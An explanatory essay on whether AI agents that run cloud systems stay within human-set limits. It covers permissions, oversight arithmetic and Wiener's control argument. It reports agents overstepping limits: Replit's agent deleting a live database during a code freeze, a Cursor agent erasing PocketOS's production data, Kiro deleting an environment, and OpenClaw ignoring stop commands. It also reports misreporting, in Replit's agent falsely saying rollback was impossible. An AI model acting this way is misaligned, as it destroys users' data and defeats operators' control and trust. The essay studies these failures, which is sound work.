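# Whether agentic cloud systems will stay within human-set limits as their speed and scope grow

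## What agentic cloud systems are and where the question comes from

Agentic cloud operations means running cloud systems with AI agents that monitor the systems, diagnose faults and propose or carry out repairs. An agent is a language model connected to tools, which chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. Microsoft uses the term for its own approach, and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells an agent for the same work. Both companies promise that people set the limits within which the agents act. It is unclear whether they can keep that promise, because the agents are becoming faster, more numerous and wider in scope, while people have no more working hours than before to review what the agents do.

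### Clouds, control planes and permissions

A cloud provider rents out servers, storage, databases and networks in its data centres. Customers pay by use and can get a new server within minutes. People and programs create, change and delete these resources through a set of interfaces called the control plane. The data plane carries the work the resources are used for, such as handling requests from an online shop's visitors. A control-plane request is usually short whatever its effect, so deleting a database that holds ten years of records takes about as much typing as looking up its name.

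An engineer clicking through a web page, a script on a timer and an AI agent all send the control plane the same kinds of request. The provider's software checks which identity sent each request and what that identity may do. Providers bundle these permissions into roles. A role might let its holder read logs and performance figures but not restart a server, and a program that takes on the role can do anything the role allows, for any reason. Security engineers therefore try to give each identity only the permissions its task needs, a principle called least privilege. AWS advised customers using its own operations agent to grant read-only permissions, leave out services that the application does not use, and list specific actions instead of wildcards, which cover many actions at once. Customers set the agent's limits with an Agent Space, which AWS describes as a container that uses roles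 and connections to tools to determine what one agent can access.

Cloud automation is much older than agents. Scripts already change passwords on a schedule, and pipelines (chains of automatic steps) already deploy new code when a developer submits it. In a training module for engineers, Microsoft calls such tools deterministic: the same input produces the same output, and in an unexpected situation the tool stops or fails. An agent starts from a goal, picks tools, and uses the result of each step to adjust the next one. If the name for a new resource is already in use, for example, a script fails, while an agent may choose another name and carry on. Customers want agents for this flexibility, but it limits what a reviewer can check in advance. An engineer can read every command in a script before it runs, but an agent produces its commands as it works, so the reviewer can examine only its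 goal, tools and permissions beforehand.

### One incident, from alarm to repair

In *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026), a team at AWS describes such an agent at work. The team runs the data plane of Kiro, AWS's AI coding tool, which passes developers' requests to language models from several companies. The account follows one alarm minute by minute. The alarm fired at 2:33 on a Sunday morning because responses from one model were stalling midway. Monitoring software then opened a ticket, the record in which engineers track a fault. A dispatcher program watches the ticket queue and starts a separate agent session for each ticket.

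The agent has an index of 107 playbooks, which are written instructions for particular kinds of fault, and opens the full text of one only when it fits the ticket. For this ticket, it measured the fault, classified it, ruled out competing explanations and posted a diagnosis that either a bug or a change in capacity was silently stalling the streams and affecting customers. Every claim in the post linked to the query that produced it. The investigation took 13 minutes and 35 seconds. The on-call engineer then read the brief, considered the choice it left open and typed one sentence saying what to do next.

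The agent could not have made the repair itself. Its roles in the team's AWS accounts are read-only, and the setup blocks requests for administrator rights. Only people may resolve a ticket or change its severity. The agent has begun to draft code fixes and new alarm thresholds, and a person must review each draft. Somarouthu reports that 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read data, which the team considers safe, and that the team can add checks to the rest. But that percentage doesn't measure how much damage one of the remaining 3.1% could do. The agent handles about 250 investigations a month, or roughly eight a day, so an engineer can plausibly still read every brief. This is a supplier's account of its own product. It is good evidence that one expert team can divide the work this way, but much weaker evidence about other companies.

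AWS's commercial product, DevOps Agent, adds the missing last step. Since 25 August 2026, according to AWS's *What's new*, customers can let the agent perform "directed actions", operations that a person explicitly asks for, such as the steps of a repair plan from an earlier investigation. Actions that create or modify resources are off by default, and a customer enables them by giving the agent a second, more powerful role. This role sets the upper limit on what the agent can do in the account, according to AWS documentation quoted in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, a hands-on test by the Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod. An operator must approve each action when it comes up, and the agent's session then covers only that operation. The tester still found the role's permissions rather broad compared with the careful read-only guardrails that came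 before.

Research supports the two halves of this story unequally. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, reviewed work on language models in network and IT operations and arranged the systems on a ladder of autonomy. They define each rung k by three things:

A_k = (T_k^read, T_k^write, G_k)

The first two terms are the tools the agent may use to read and the tools it may use to make changes. G is the set of gates it cannot bypass, such as policy checks, approvals and rollback rules. A read-only assistant is at the bottom of the ladder, and a controller that continuously makes changes and verifies the results is at the top.

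In the survey's sample incident, a service slows down after a routine deployment. The agent looks up recent changes, runs a few well-chosen queries and proposes a remedy, such as switching off the new feature. Any change must pass policy checks and go first to a small part of the system, with automatic rollback if things get worse. Bilal and colleagues found comparatively strong evidence for agents that retrieve and diagnose, and substantially less complete evidence for agents that change configurations or act in a closed loop. The Kiro agent mostly does the retrieval and diagnosis that the stronger evidence covers. However, the terms of the definition don't have to grow together. A company can add write tools in an afternoon without changing the gates.

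### Two promises that may conflict

Microsoft introduced agentic cloud operations in 2026 as a new way of running Azure, its cloud. It argues that applications and AI workloads now change too constantly for manual methods, that programmable infrastructure "enables action at machine speed", and that agents can act within defined guardrails. The agents are part of Azure Copilot, its assistant for cloud customers, and handle work from migration and deployment to troubleshooting. Microsoft promises that every action an agent starts will follow existing policies and access controls, and that people can review and trace it. In another post, published after its Build conference, Microsoft describes a vision in which policy governs every action, "with humans always in the loop".

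In the strict sense, a human in the loop is a person who must approve an action before it happens, so the system can act no faster than that person can approve. Suppose agents propose sixty changes an hour and an engineer needs five minutes to judge each one. One engineer can judge twelve an hour. Either the company assigns five engineers to the task, or the other forty-eight changes wait and the system loses its speed, or the engineer spends only a minute on each change and gives up much of the judgement.

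Microsoft's training module offers one way to reconcile the promises, in which agents do the searching and the engineer decides on the fix, as the Kiro team does. This speeds up the investigation, but the repair still waits for a person, which works while there are few decisions. Alternatively, people could write policies beforehand and inspect records afterwards, without approving individual actions. That could run at machine speed, but some actions might never be reviewed, and any review would come after the change was in place. The post does not define "in the loop", so a customer cannot tell from it which arrangement Microsoft is promising.

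When AWS added code review to DevOps Agent, it wrote that AI coding tools had increased the number of proposed changes faster than reviewers could handle them, and that teams under pressure approve changes without examining them thoroughly. AWS was selling a remedy and was discussing code before release, not live repairs, but the pattern it described is the one the arithmetic above predicts. Google's *AI in SRE* (SRE is site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping services running) calls it counterproductive to preserve manual intervention skills that do not scale. Google wants its engineers to stop responding to incidents directly and to design the guardrails for the agents that do.

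### AWS's agent, from preview to successor

AWS expanded the scope of its DevOps Agent within four months. AWS (2025) released the agent as a preview on 2 December 2025 to investigate incidents and suggest improvements. On 31 March 2026, AWS (2026) made it generally available and extended its investigations to applications in Microsoft's Azure and in customers' own data centres. InfoQ (2026) reported that many developers in a popular Reddit thread questioned the lack of an accountability model. The thread shows what prospective users wanted to know, but it is not evidence of a fault in the product.

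AWS added write access next. In June it created *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy*, a ready-made set of permissions for changes that an operator has approved, and in August it documented directed actions. According to AWS's change log, from September an event in a connected system could start a customer's custom agent, which until then had run on a schedule. In November AWS let teams connect an entire organizational unit, a group of accounts, to an Agent Space instead of connecting one account at a time.

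At its re:Invent conference in December 2026, AWS presented Ops Agent as the successor to DevOps Agent and made it generally available. According to MarketBeat, whose report is machine-written, Ops Agent can review changes before production and help investigate and resolve issues, while its networking and financial operations features are still in preview. AWS also announced Greenlight, a service that uses mathematical logic to check agents' actions against rules.

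### How many organisations use such agents

Buyers want agentic cloud systems to save time. AWS quotes Western Governors University, an online university, as saying it resolved one disruption in 28 minutes instead of an estimated two hours. A manager at the accounting firm KPMG told Microsoft that Microsoft's observability agent had saved an estimated 250 engineering hours a month. Both savings are customers' estimates that the seller chose to publish.

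The extent of adoption is harder to establish. Microsoft, a vendor, reports that 79% of organisations already deploy agentic AI in production, based on research it conducted with a firm named Material. The figure covers agentic AI in general, so it could include an organisation whose only agent answers customers' questions. There appears to be no independent count of organisations that let agents operate their cloud systems. The closest is a survey by SANS, a security training organisation. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* reports that 76% of organisations in that survey saw sharp growth in non-human identities, the accounts under which programs log in. Agents need such accounts, but so do ordinary scripts, so the figure does not measure adoption.

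Reports from re:Invent suggest more caution than Microsoft's 79% figure does. AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, said there that customers commonly cite lack of trust as their reason for keeping agents out of production. ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*, which reported the speech, adds that most organisations have people check each step an agent takes. MarketBeat reports that Delta Air Lines also keeps its agents under human supervision. Garman was launching a product that addresses distrust, so he had reason to stress it. Both accounts could be true if many organisations run a few agents on small tasks under supervision, but no survey cited here tests that.

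### Three questions

The promise that agents will stay within human-set limits can fail in three ways, and evidence about one is of little use in judging the others.

An agent might cross its limits by disregarding an instruction or by finding a way to do something it lacks permission to do. According to ITWeb, Garman calculated that an agent with a 0.1% error rate per loop has about a 35% chance of success over 1,000 loops. The exact value, 0.999 to the power of 1,000, is nearer 37%. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that a single error spoils the whole run, and many errors cross no limit. It still shows why an error rate that looks negligible in a single task matters to a company whose agents take millions of steps.

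Even if the agents behave perfectly, people may be unable to notice a problem and intervene, and then nobody could know that the agents were behaving well. AWS promises a journal of every reasoning step and action, but a journal helps only if somebody reads it in time to act. The Kiro engineer at 2:46 in the morning had one brief to read, with links to the evidence. An engineer with fifty briefs would have less time to open the links in each. Alarm thresholds also determine when people learn of a fault. The Kiro agent now drafts changes to those thresholds, so human review of its drafts matters more than the label "tuning" suggests.

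People write limits for the systems they have in mind at the time, so the limits may no longer express what people want as those systems grow. A role that was sensible for one account may grant far too much access once a team connects a whole organizational unit. Instructions also change over time. After an unfamiliar incident, the Kiro agent drafts a new playbook, and engineers and a nightly program curate the collection. Somarouthu admits that the pipeline for storing lessons at one point accepted whatever text was pending. Such text steers later sessions, so a mistake in it can change what the agent tries to do without anyone having chosen that change. The agent could then obey all its rules while staff watch it closely, and still do something nobody wanted.

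## What it means to stay within a limit

A limit on an agent can apply to its access (which systems it may reach), its actions (which operations it may perform), its outcomes (which results it may bring about) or its purpose (what the person who gave it the task wanted). Software can check only some of these, and a supplier that promises an agent will stay within limits could mean any of them.

### Access, actions, outcomes and purpose

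Suppose an agent looks after an online shop that runs on fifty servers.

| Limit on | Example | When software can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The agent may reach the test system but not the live shop | Before each request |
| Actions | The agent may restart servers but not delete them | Before each request |
| Outcomes | At least forty servers must keep running | Beforehand if the effect is predictable, otherwise afterwards |
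| Purpose | The agent should fix the slow checkout page and leave the rest alone | Never with certainty |

Cloud permissions can limit access and actions because each control-plane request specifies a resource and an operation. But the outcome of an action also depends on the state of the system. Restarting one server does no harm while forty-nine others are running, but it takes the service offline if the others are already down.

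It is even harder to tell whether an agent has kept to its user's purpose. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) argues that intent has no formal definition, so any decision to authorise an action rests on only an estimate of what the person wanted. Software can check whether an agent stayed under budget or opened only permitted files, but it can't observe what somebody had in mind. Asking the person afterwards doesn't settle the matter, because people judge a decision by how it turned out. The paper recommends instead that systems show users the estimate and how certain it is.

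*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) proposes a way to use such estimates. An agent's credentials can legitimately allow more than a particular request requires, so the paper's software uses each request to create a certificate of what the task needs. The certificate can only narrow the agent's standing permissions, so a wrong estimate may block useful work but can't give the agent new powers.

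An agent can also serve its user's purpose while acting against the organisation's wishes. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of permission systems, distinguishes intent alignment, the aim of having an agent follow its user's goals and values, from permissions, which the system enforces and must sometimes work against those goals. If an employee asks an agent to copy customer records to a private laptop, an agent that does what the user wants will copy them, so the employer needs a limit on access.

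### Instructed and enforced limits

People can instruct an agent to stay within a limit, or they can enforce the limit with software outside the agent. An instructed limit holds only if the agent follows it, while an enforced limit blocks the action whatever the agent decides. "Do not touch the live database" is an instructed limit when someone types it into a prompt, and it becomes an enforced limit when an administrator removes the agent's permission to reach that database. An enforced limit can still be too loose, because the software applies whatever permissions it has been given.

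Instructions influence what agents do. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) introduced a benchmark for cases where coding agents finish a harmless task but also take actions the user never authorised. In one scenario, three of four agent products destroyed an old settings file. According to a review, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), the benchmark covered 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs, with four products and six underlying models. Products that let the agent continue on its own had substantially higher rates of unrequested action than OpenHands, which asks before continuing. Removing the sentence that stated what the agent was authorised to do raised the rate for one product, Claude Code, from 0.0% to 17.1%.

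The review takes this as a sign that the agent responds to a familiar kind of sentence and does not work out the boundaries from the task. The written limit worked very well in that test, but *Overeager Coding Agents* points out that users rarely list what is off-limits.

A written limit must also still be in the agent's working memory when the agent acts. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, describes how a researcher at Meta let an assistant called OpenClaw sort her email. She told it to suggest deletions and do nothing until she approved. The agent's memory system dropped the instruction, and it began deleting messages in bulk. She sent several stop commands from her phone, but the deletions continued until she terminated the process by hand.

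### The gap between permitted and acceptable

The difference between obeying permissions and doing acceptable work can be stated exactly. Write one run of an agent as a sequence of actions (a_1, a_2, …, a_n), where each action is an operation on a particular resource. Let c(a) equal 1 if the agent's role allows action a, and 0 if it does not. The permitted sequences are then

P = { (a_1, …, a_n) : c(a_i) = 1 for every i }

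Let G be the set of acceptable sequences, those that serve the purpose of the task and lead to results people can accept. If the role allows everything the task might need, G lies inside P. But P is normally larger, and the difference

D = P − G

contains every run in which the agent obeys all its permissions and still does something unacceptable.

Harm from permitted actions is hard to rule out when a check judges each action alone. If an online shop's agent may restart any server, it may restart all fifty at once and take the shop offline. The check treats every restart the same way, so it must allow all of them or none. Forbidding restarts would prevent the outage but make the agent much less useful.

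Security researchers describe the same problem with stolen data. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling agents as they run, gives the example of an agent that is allowed to read a confidential file and to send email, and leaks the file by reading it and then emailing it. *Bounded Agents* (2026) calls this unsafe composition. It also describes a simpler failure, intent violation, in which each action is permitted but is unrelated or contrary to the task. Even a run consisting of a single permitted deletion is in D if the task didn't call for it.

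The principle of least privilege reduces D by shrinking P, but a review of one agent's permissions can miss part of the danger. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) notes that an agent without access to sensitive data may still have the authority to approve someone else's access. An agent may also influence other agents and, through their permissions, do more than its own permissions allow.

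Inspecting P quickly becomes impractical as scope widens. With twenty permitted actions, there are 20^10, or about ten trillion, possible sequences of ten steps. With thirty, there are about 590 trillion. Most of these sequences are pointless or harmless, so the count doesn't measure risk, but nobody can find the bad ones by reading them all.

A check that remembers earlier actions can do better than c. For example, it could allow five restarts an hour and refuse the sixth. AARM proposes judging each action against both a fixed policy and the context, meaning what the agent has already accessed and what the user originally asked for. In February 2026, it claimed that no existing system could block actions on both grounds. Rule engines and mathematical proofs can enforce conditions of this kind, but someone must first write them down. For any open-ended task, people can describe G only in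 part, because G depends partly on purpose, which has no formal definition.

### Replit, July 2025

Replit sells an agent that builds software from requests in ordinary language. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent days testing it on an application with a database of business contacts. He had put the project under a "code and action freeze", and SFist (2025) reports that he had also told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". The agent nevertheless deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). It told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data himself.

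The freeze was an instructed limit on actions, and the agent crossed it. There was no enforced limit on access to stop it. SaaStr describes the mixing of development and production data as the biggest issue, because the agent had direct access to the production database during development sessions, with no layer separating the two.

Replit's response fits that diagnosis. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion should never have been possible and announced automatic separation of the development and production databases. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to the development database, while the published application uses the production one. An agent that disregards a freeze can still ruin development data, but its changes there don't directly modify live records. Masad also promised a planning-only mode, which would have the product enforce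 the freeze instead of relying on the agent to follow an instruction.

When Lemkin questioned the agent, it generated an explanation that it had panicked at empty query results and violated explicit instructions. News reports emphasized this explanation, but it is poor evidence of what caused the deletion, because the same agent had just given him a false account of whether he could recover his data.

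### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, had a coding agent working on a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. The agent was Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) reports that the agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. It used a credential that gave it far more access than the task required. The deletion erased the production database and its volume backups within nine seconds.

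There were written rules in this case too. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane reproduces one that the agent cited afterwards, and says it matches Cursor's documented instructions and his own project rules. It prohibits destructive or irreversible "git commands" unless the user asks for them. Git manages versions of code, and deleting a cloud volume is not a git command. The agent therefore defeated the rule's evident purpose but arguably didn't break its wording, a weakness of any instruction written with particular accidents in mind. The agent plainly went beyond its task, since nobody had asked it to delete anything. Crane concludes that system prompts, the standing instructions a product gives its model, are "advisory, not enforcing".

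The enforced limit on access was too wide, and Crane and Railway disagree about whose fault that was. Crane says that customers could not restrict Railway's tokens, the credentials that programs use. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab lists tokens that reach only one project or environment, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Both may be partly right, because the tokens on Abdelwahab's list differ in which systems they reach but, apart from a type intended for third-party applications, not in which operations they allow.

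PocketOS also lacked an enforced limit on outcomes. A customer who deleted a volume through Railway's web dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the API took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the delay to API deletions. The delay prevents permanent loss without blocking the deletion, and nobody has to estimate the agent's reason for it. Railway had recovered the data by 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic, so public knowledge of the agent's instructions rests largely on Crane's account.

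### AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025

The facts of the AWS case are in dispute. In December 2025, Cost Explorer, the service AWS customers use to track their cloud spending, was interrupted. The Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, that engineers had allowed the coding tool Kiro to make changes. Kiro is separate from the read-only agent that investigates faults for Kiro's own team. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer and gave them the same permissions. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

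In a reply that GeekWire says was titled *Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI*, Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". Amazon said that the event affected one service in one of 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries, and that the same misconfigured role could have caused it with any developer tool or by manual action. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected, which made this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". Amazon also said the newspaper's claim that a second event had hit AWS was entirely false.

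The accounts of the December event conflict less than their tone suggests. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that the agent had deleted a production environment. The Financial Times's sources describe what the agent did, and Amazon explains why nothing stopped it, so the two accounts can both be true. It is unclear whether the engineer approved the deletion. AWS says that Kiro requests authorisation by default, while a senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention". Outsiders can't settle the point, because Amazon has a product to defend, the sources are anonymous, and the postmortem was internal.

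In this case the engineer's role set an enforced limit on access and actions, and the agent stayed within it. If the newspaper's account is right, the agent went against the purpose of the task, since the engineers wanted it to solve a problem and it caused a 13-hour interruption. The role was broader than AWS had intended, and the second approval was missing. Amazon afterwards made peer review mandatory for production access.

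### Whether correct permissions would have been enough

Huang's essay, published by Tech Policy Press in June 2026, treats the Replit and AWS cases as examples of one structural fault. People authorise tasks in ordinary language, and software authorises operations such as running a command or opening a file, but nobody authorises the outcomes, which is where harm occurs. Huang argues that Amazon's engineers authorised a tool to help with coding, but no one authorised it to judge that deleting a production environment was the right repair. A log might list forty-seven approvals without showing what outcome they lead to. On this view, more approvals of single operations would not help, even if reviewers never tired of giving them. Huang adds that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems but does not specify the level at which it must operate.

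Amazon's reply implies that the agent's judgement would not have mattered if its role had been configured correctly. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) makes a more general version of this argument, calling the gap between what agents can do and what they should do "an authorization problem, not an alignment problem". It compares today's agents to early multi-user computers, which lacked role-based access control.

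The cases support Amazon more than Huang acknowledges. In all three (taking the Financial Times' account of AWS as correct), the damage came from deletion, which any engineer would recognise as dangerous and which a narrower permission would have blocked. None is a clear example of harm from a combination of innocent steps, though Huang describes the Replit disaster as many plausible operations strung together, none of which triggered a hard stop. Huang also overstates the pressure on Amazon's engineers, writing that they had to use the company's AI tool for at least 80% of their weekly work. According to Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems*, the goal was for 80% of developers to use AI for coding at least once a week.

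But Amazon's argument assumes that a correct set of permissions exists. It probably does for a coding tool, which seldom needs to delete a production environment. For an operations agent, though, deleting and rebuilding a broken environment can be a good repair, and an ordinary role that allows this also lets the agent delete and rebuild a healthy one. So Amazon is right about jobs that don't require the dangerous operation, since administrators can withhold the permission, but for jobs that do, somebody or something has to judge the particular case.

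Amazon's own remedy, peer review, adds a person's judgement of a particular change, which a correct access role alone would not supply. Human engineers need review as well, so the remedy isn't an admission that AI was to blame. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that nobody should have that much access without peer review, "AI or not". The Stack pointed out, though, that AWS had not specified who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access.

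Amazon is right that any tool could have caused the outage, but that reveals little about how likely each tool is to cause one. Unlike a script, an agent may delete something when the request never mentioned deletion, as happened at PocketOS. Abdelwahab writes that an agent works from an interpretation of its task, and that this interpretation can drift. Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools. Fortune (2026) reports that internal documents about a later series of Amazon incidents originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, and that someone deleted the reference before a meeting. Amazon says that only one of those incidents involved AI, and that AI did not cause it. Nobody has published a comparison of how often agents and engineers with the same permissions make destructive errors, which would settle the matter.

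Huang would check outcomes instead. If nobody can formally specify the expected result, Huang argues, the instruction "has granted a license" rather than defined a task. The idea draws on Google DeepMind's framework *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), which Huang reads as advising people to assign only tasks whose results software can verify. Huang also cites the framework's Delegation Capability Tokens. *Intelligent AI Delegation* presents these as a possibility, among "merely illustrative examples", and describes them as attenuated authorisation tokens, credentials whose authority shrinks as one agent passes work to another. They would restrict what an agent may do, a level of control Huang considers insufficient.

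Verifying results goes further, and it works well for some cloud tasks. An engineer could ask an agent to bring the checkout page's response time below a fixed figure without deleting data, and software could test both conditions. Verification works much less well for a request to tidy up an old account, because the engineer may not know what the account contains. Even in the checkout example, an agent could meet both conditions by switching off the fraud check to make the page faster.

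## How speed, volume and scope outrun human review

Agents can outrun human review in four ways. They can act before anyone reacts, take more actions than anyone can check, reach more systems than one reviewer knows, and do work that is hard to understand afterwards. Easing one of these problems may not ease the others.

### Four pressures on reviewers

An agent can finish doing harm before a person can step in. The agent at PocketOS deleted a database and its backups within nine seconds. Even if an alert had gone out after one second, an engineer would have had only eight seconds to read it, understand it and find the right control. A delay before deletions took effect would have given engineers more time to respond, whereas hiring more of them would not have.

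A delay does little to reduce the number of actions. If every change waits a day before it becomes permanent, reviewers have longer to look at each one, but just as many new changes arrive every hour. The company needs more reviewers or fewer changes that require review.

When an agent can change many systems, a reviewer may not know enough about all of them to judge whether a change is safe. For example, an agent with access to a database and a billing system can make a database change that causes a fault in billing. A database engineer may correctly judge that the change is safe for the database without knowing that the billing system depends on what is being changed. Adding more database engineers would not help, because they would miss the same dependency. Including a reviewer from the billing team would help, but it would double the labour of each review.

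Even a reviewer with enough time and knowledge may be unable to work out why an agent did something or whether the result is right. Summaries are faster to read than full logs, but they leave out facts and make the reviewer depend on whatever wrote them.

Some remedies for one pressure make another worse. Splitting one agent with wide access into ten with narrow access limits the damage each can do, but the ten pass work to one another, and reviewers also have to follow those exchanges.

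### Reviewing 6,000 actions an hour

Take a company that runs 200 agents, each of which takes 30 consequential actions an hour, such as restarting a server or changing a permission. Together they take 6,000. If a person needs two minutes to review an action, the company needs

200 × 30 × 2 / 60 = 200 reviewers

working without a break, or one for every agent. Because the agents also run at night and at weekends, keeping 200 people on duty would take 840 employees on 40-hour weeks.

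The company could send only 1% of actions to people for review. That leaves 60 an hour, which take 120 minutes to review, so it needs at least two reviewers, and two would have no spare time. If ten requests arrived at once, a queue would form, and the two reviewers could clear it only if later requests came in more slowly than average. With a third reviewer, each would spend two-thirds of their time on reviews.

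The other 5,940 actions go ahead unreviewed. If 0.1% of all actions are wrong, about six go wrong every hour, or 144 a day. How many of these errors reviewers see depends on how the company picks the 60 actions for review. If it picked at random, an error would reach a reviewer about once every 17 hours. A perfect rule would include all six errors in the 60, but reviewers would still have to tell them apart from 54 sound actions, and they might trust the machine's output too readily, a habit known as automation bias. The selection rule therefore matters at least as much as the reviewers. A rule that escalates every deletion is easy to write, but a rule that catches harmful setting changes that look harmless is much harder.

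These figures are invented to show the arithmetic. The Kiro team's agent handles about eight investigations a day, and its engineers are far from oversight saturation, which occurs when agents produce more activity than their reviewers can examine. The example also treats all errors as equal, although six failed restarts may matter far less than one deleted database.

### Errors over a thousand steps

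Garman's example of an agent with a 0.1% error rate over 1,000 loops makes a related point about a single long run. ITWeb reports that he thought nobody would accept its odds of success for work such as moving money or handling customer data. If p is the chance of an error at each step and n is the number of steps, the chance of a run without errors is

(1 − p)^n

With Garman's numbers, about 37% of such runs would be free of errors. Raising that to 99% would require an error rate of about one in 100,000, a hundredth of his.

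The formula holds only if errors are independent, and often they are not. An agent that mistakes the live system for the test system may make ten errors in a row from that one cause. If the average stays at one error per thousand steps but errors come in groups of ten, about 90% of thousand-step runs contain none, and the rest contain ten or more.

Test results also suggest that failures cluster on particular tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives each model several attempts at every task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports results for an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 on tasks that take a human expert 90 minutes to three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its failures were random slips at a constant rate, it would have had mixed results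 on nearly all of them. Garman's figure is therefore probably too pessimistic for tasks an agent handles well and too optimistic for tasks it can't do.

An agent can also correct its own mistakes. If it notices and repairs nine errors in ten, the effective error rate in Garman's example falls to 0.01%, and about 90% of runs succeed. But while an agent can fix a mistyped setting, it can't undo a permanent deletion.

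Errors can also cluster across agents, because 200 agents that use the same model and playbook may all go wrong together. An average of six errors an hour could mean six scattered mistakes every hour, or almost six weeks without an error followed by one hour in which all 6,000 actions are wrong. A company that hired only enough reviewers for the average would be unprepared for the second case.

### Wiener's argument and Samuel's reply

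The worry that people are too slow to control their machines is older than cloud computing. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in *Science*, argued that the slowness of human action may nullify people's control of machines. The argument has five premises:

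1. Over a limited range of operations, machines act far faster than people.
2. People may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but perhaps only long after it has finished its task.
3. Automatic programming leaves designers and operators without an effective understanding of many of the steps by which a machine reaches its conclusions.
4. People control things by feedback, so they need information about what a machine is doing before they can know whether to intervene.
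5. Some actions are so fast and irrevocable that they are over before this information arrives.

A machine can therefore remain open to human criticism in theory even if the criticism always comes too late. Wiener concluded that people who use such a machine "had better be quite sure" that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

Wiener based the third premise on programs that learned to play checkers and could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice. The fourth adds most to the usual complaint about speed, because it means that a working off switch is not enough. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he cannot sense his body's position. In another of his examples, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he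 should have stopped production. A quicker off switch would not have saved him, and the same thing could happen in a factory that was not especially fast.

The conclusion weakens if any of the premises fails. Where people can undo an action, for example, late information may still be useful.

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer known for his checkers-playing program, published a refutation in *Science* later that year. He argued that a machine has no will of its own and puts out only what people have put in. In his view, any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

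Samuel's reply concerns whether machines have aims of their own, but it does not answer the argument about timing. A program whose every rule came from a person can still do something that nobody foresaw and nobody can stop in time. Failures of ordinary automation are a good test of this, since nobody thinks the software involved had a will.

Wiener added that the same trouble arises whenever two controllers work on very different time scales, whichever is faster. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, describe such a mismatch between agents and the law. Courts decide liability slowly and after the event, while the agents keep acting. The paper promotes its own technical system for closing this gap, which is a reason to read it with some caution, but a court clearly cannot review an agent's actions as they happen.

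### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies' shares, fell by nearly 1,000 points and then recovered to close 348 points down, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). The staffs of two American regulators published the official account, CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). It traces the crash to one trader's decision to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the trader could have managed the sale personally or handed it to a broker, but chose an algorithm instead. In each minute, the algorithm offered for sale

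s_t = 0.09 × v_(t−1)

contracts, where v_(t−1) is the number that the whole market had traded in the minute before. It took no account of price or time, and finished within 20 minutes.

The rule capped the algorithm's share of trading but not its speed. If other programs responded to the selling by trading more, trading volume rose and the algorithm sold faster, even while the price was falling. The SEC Historical Society quotes the report's finding that, in a stressed market, "the automated execution of a large sell order can trigger extreme price movements". According to Benzinga's *SEC Report*, the staffs also found that when such programs interact with other trading algorithms, they can quickly drain a market of willing buyers and sellers.

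The crash supports Wiener on speed. It also fits Samuel's description, because the algorithm followed its instructions exactly, and they left out the price. More reviewers would not have helped, since there was only one order to approve and a person had chosen how to carry it out, but a price limit might have. The market had circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when prices fall far enough, but the crash did not trigger any of the market-wide ones.

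### The AWS outage of October 2025

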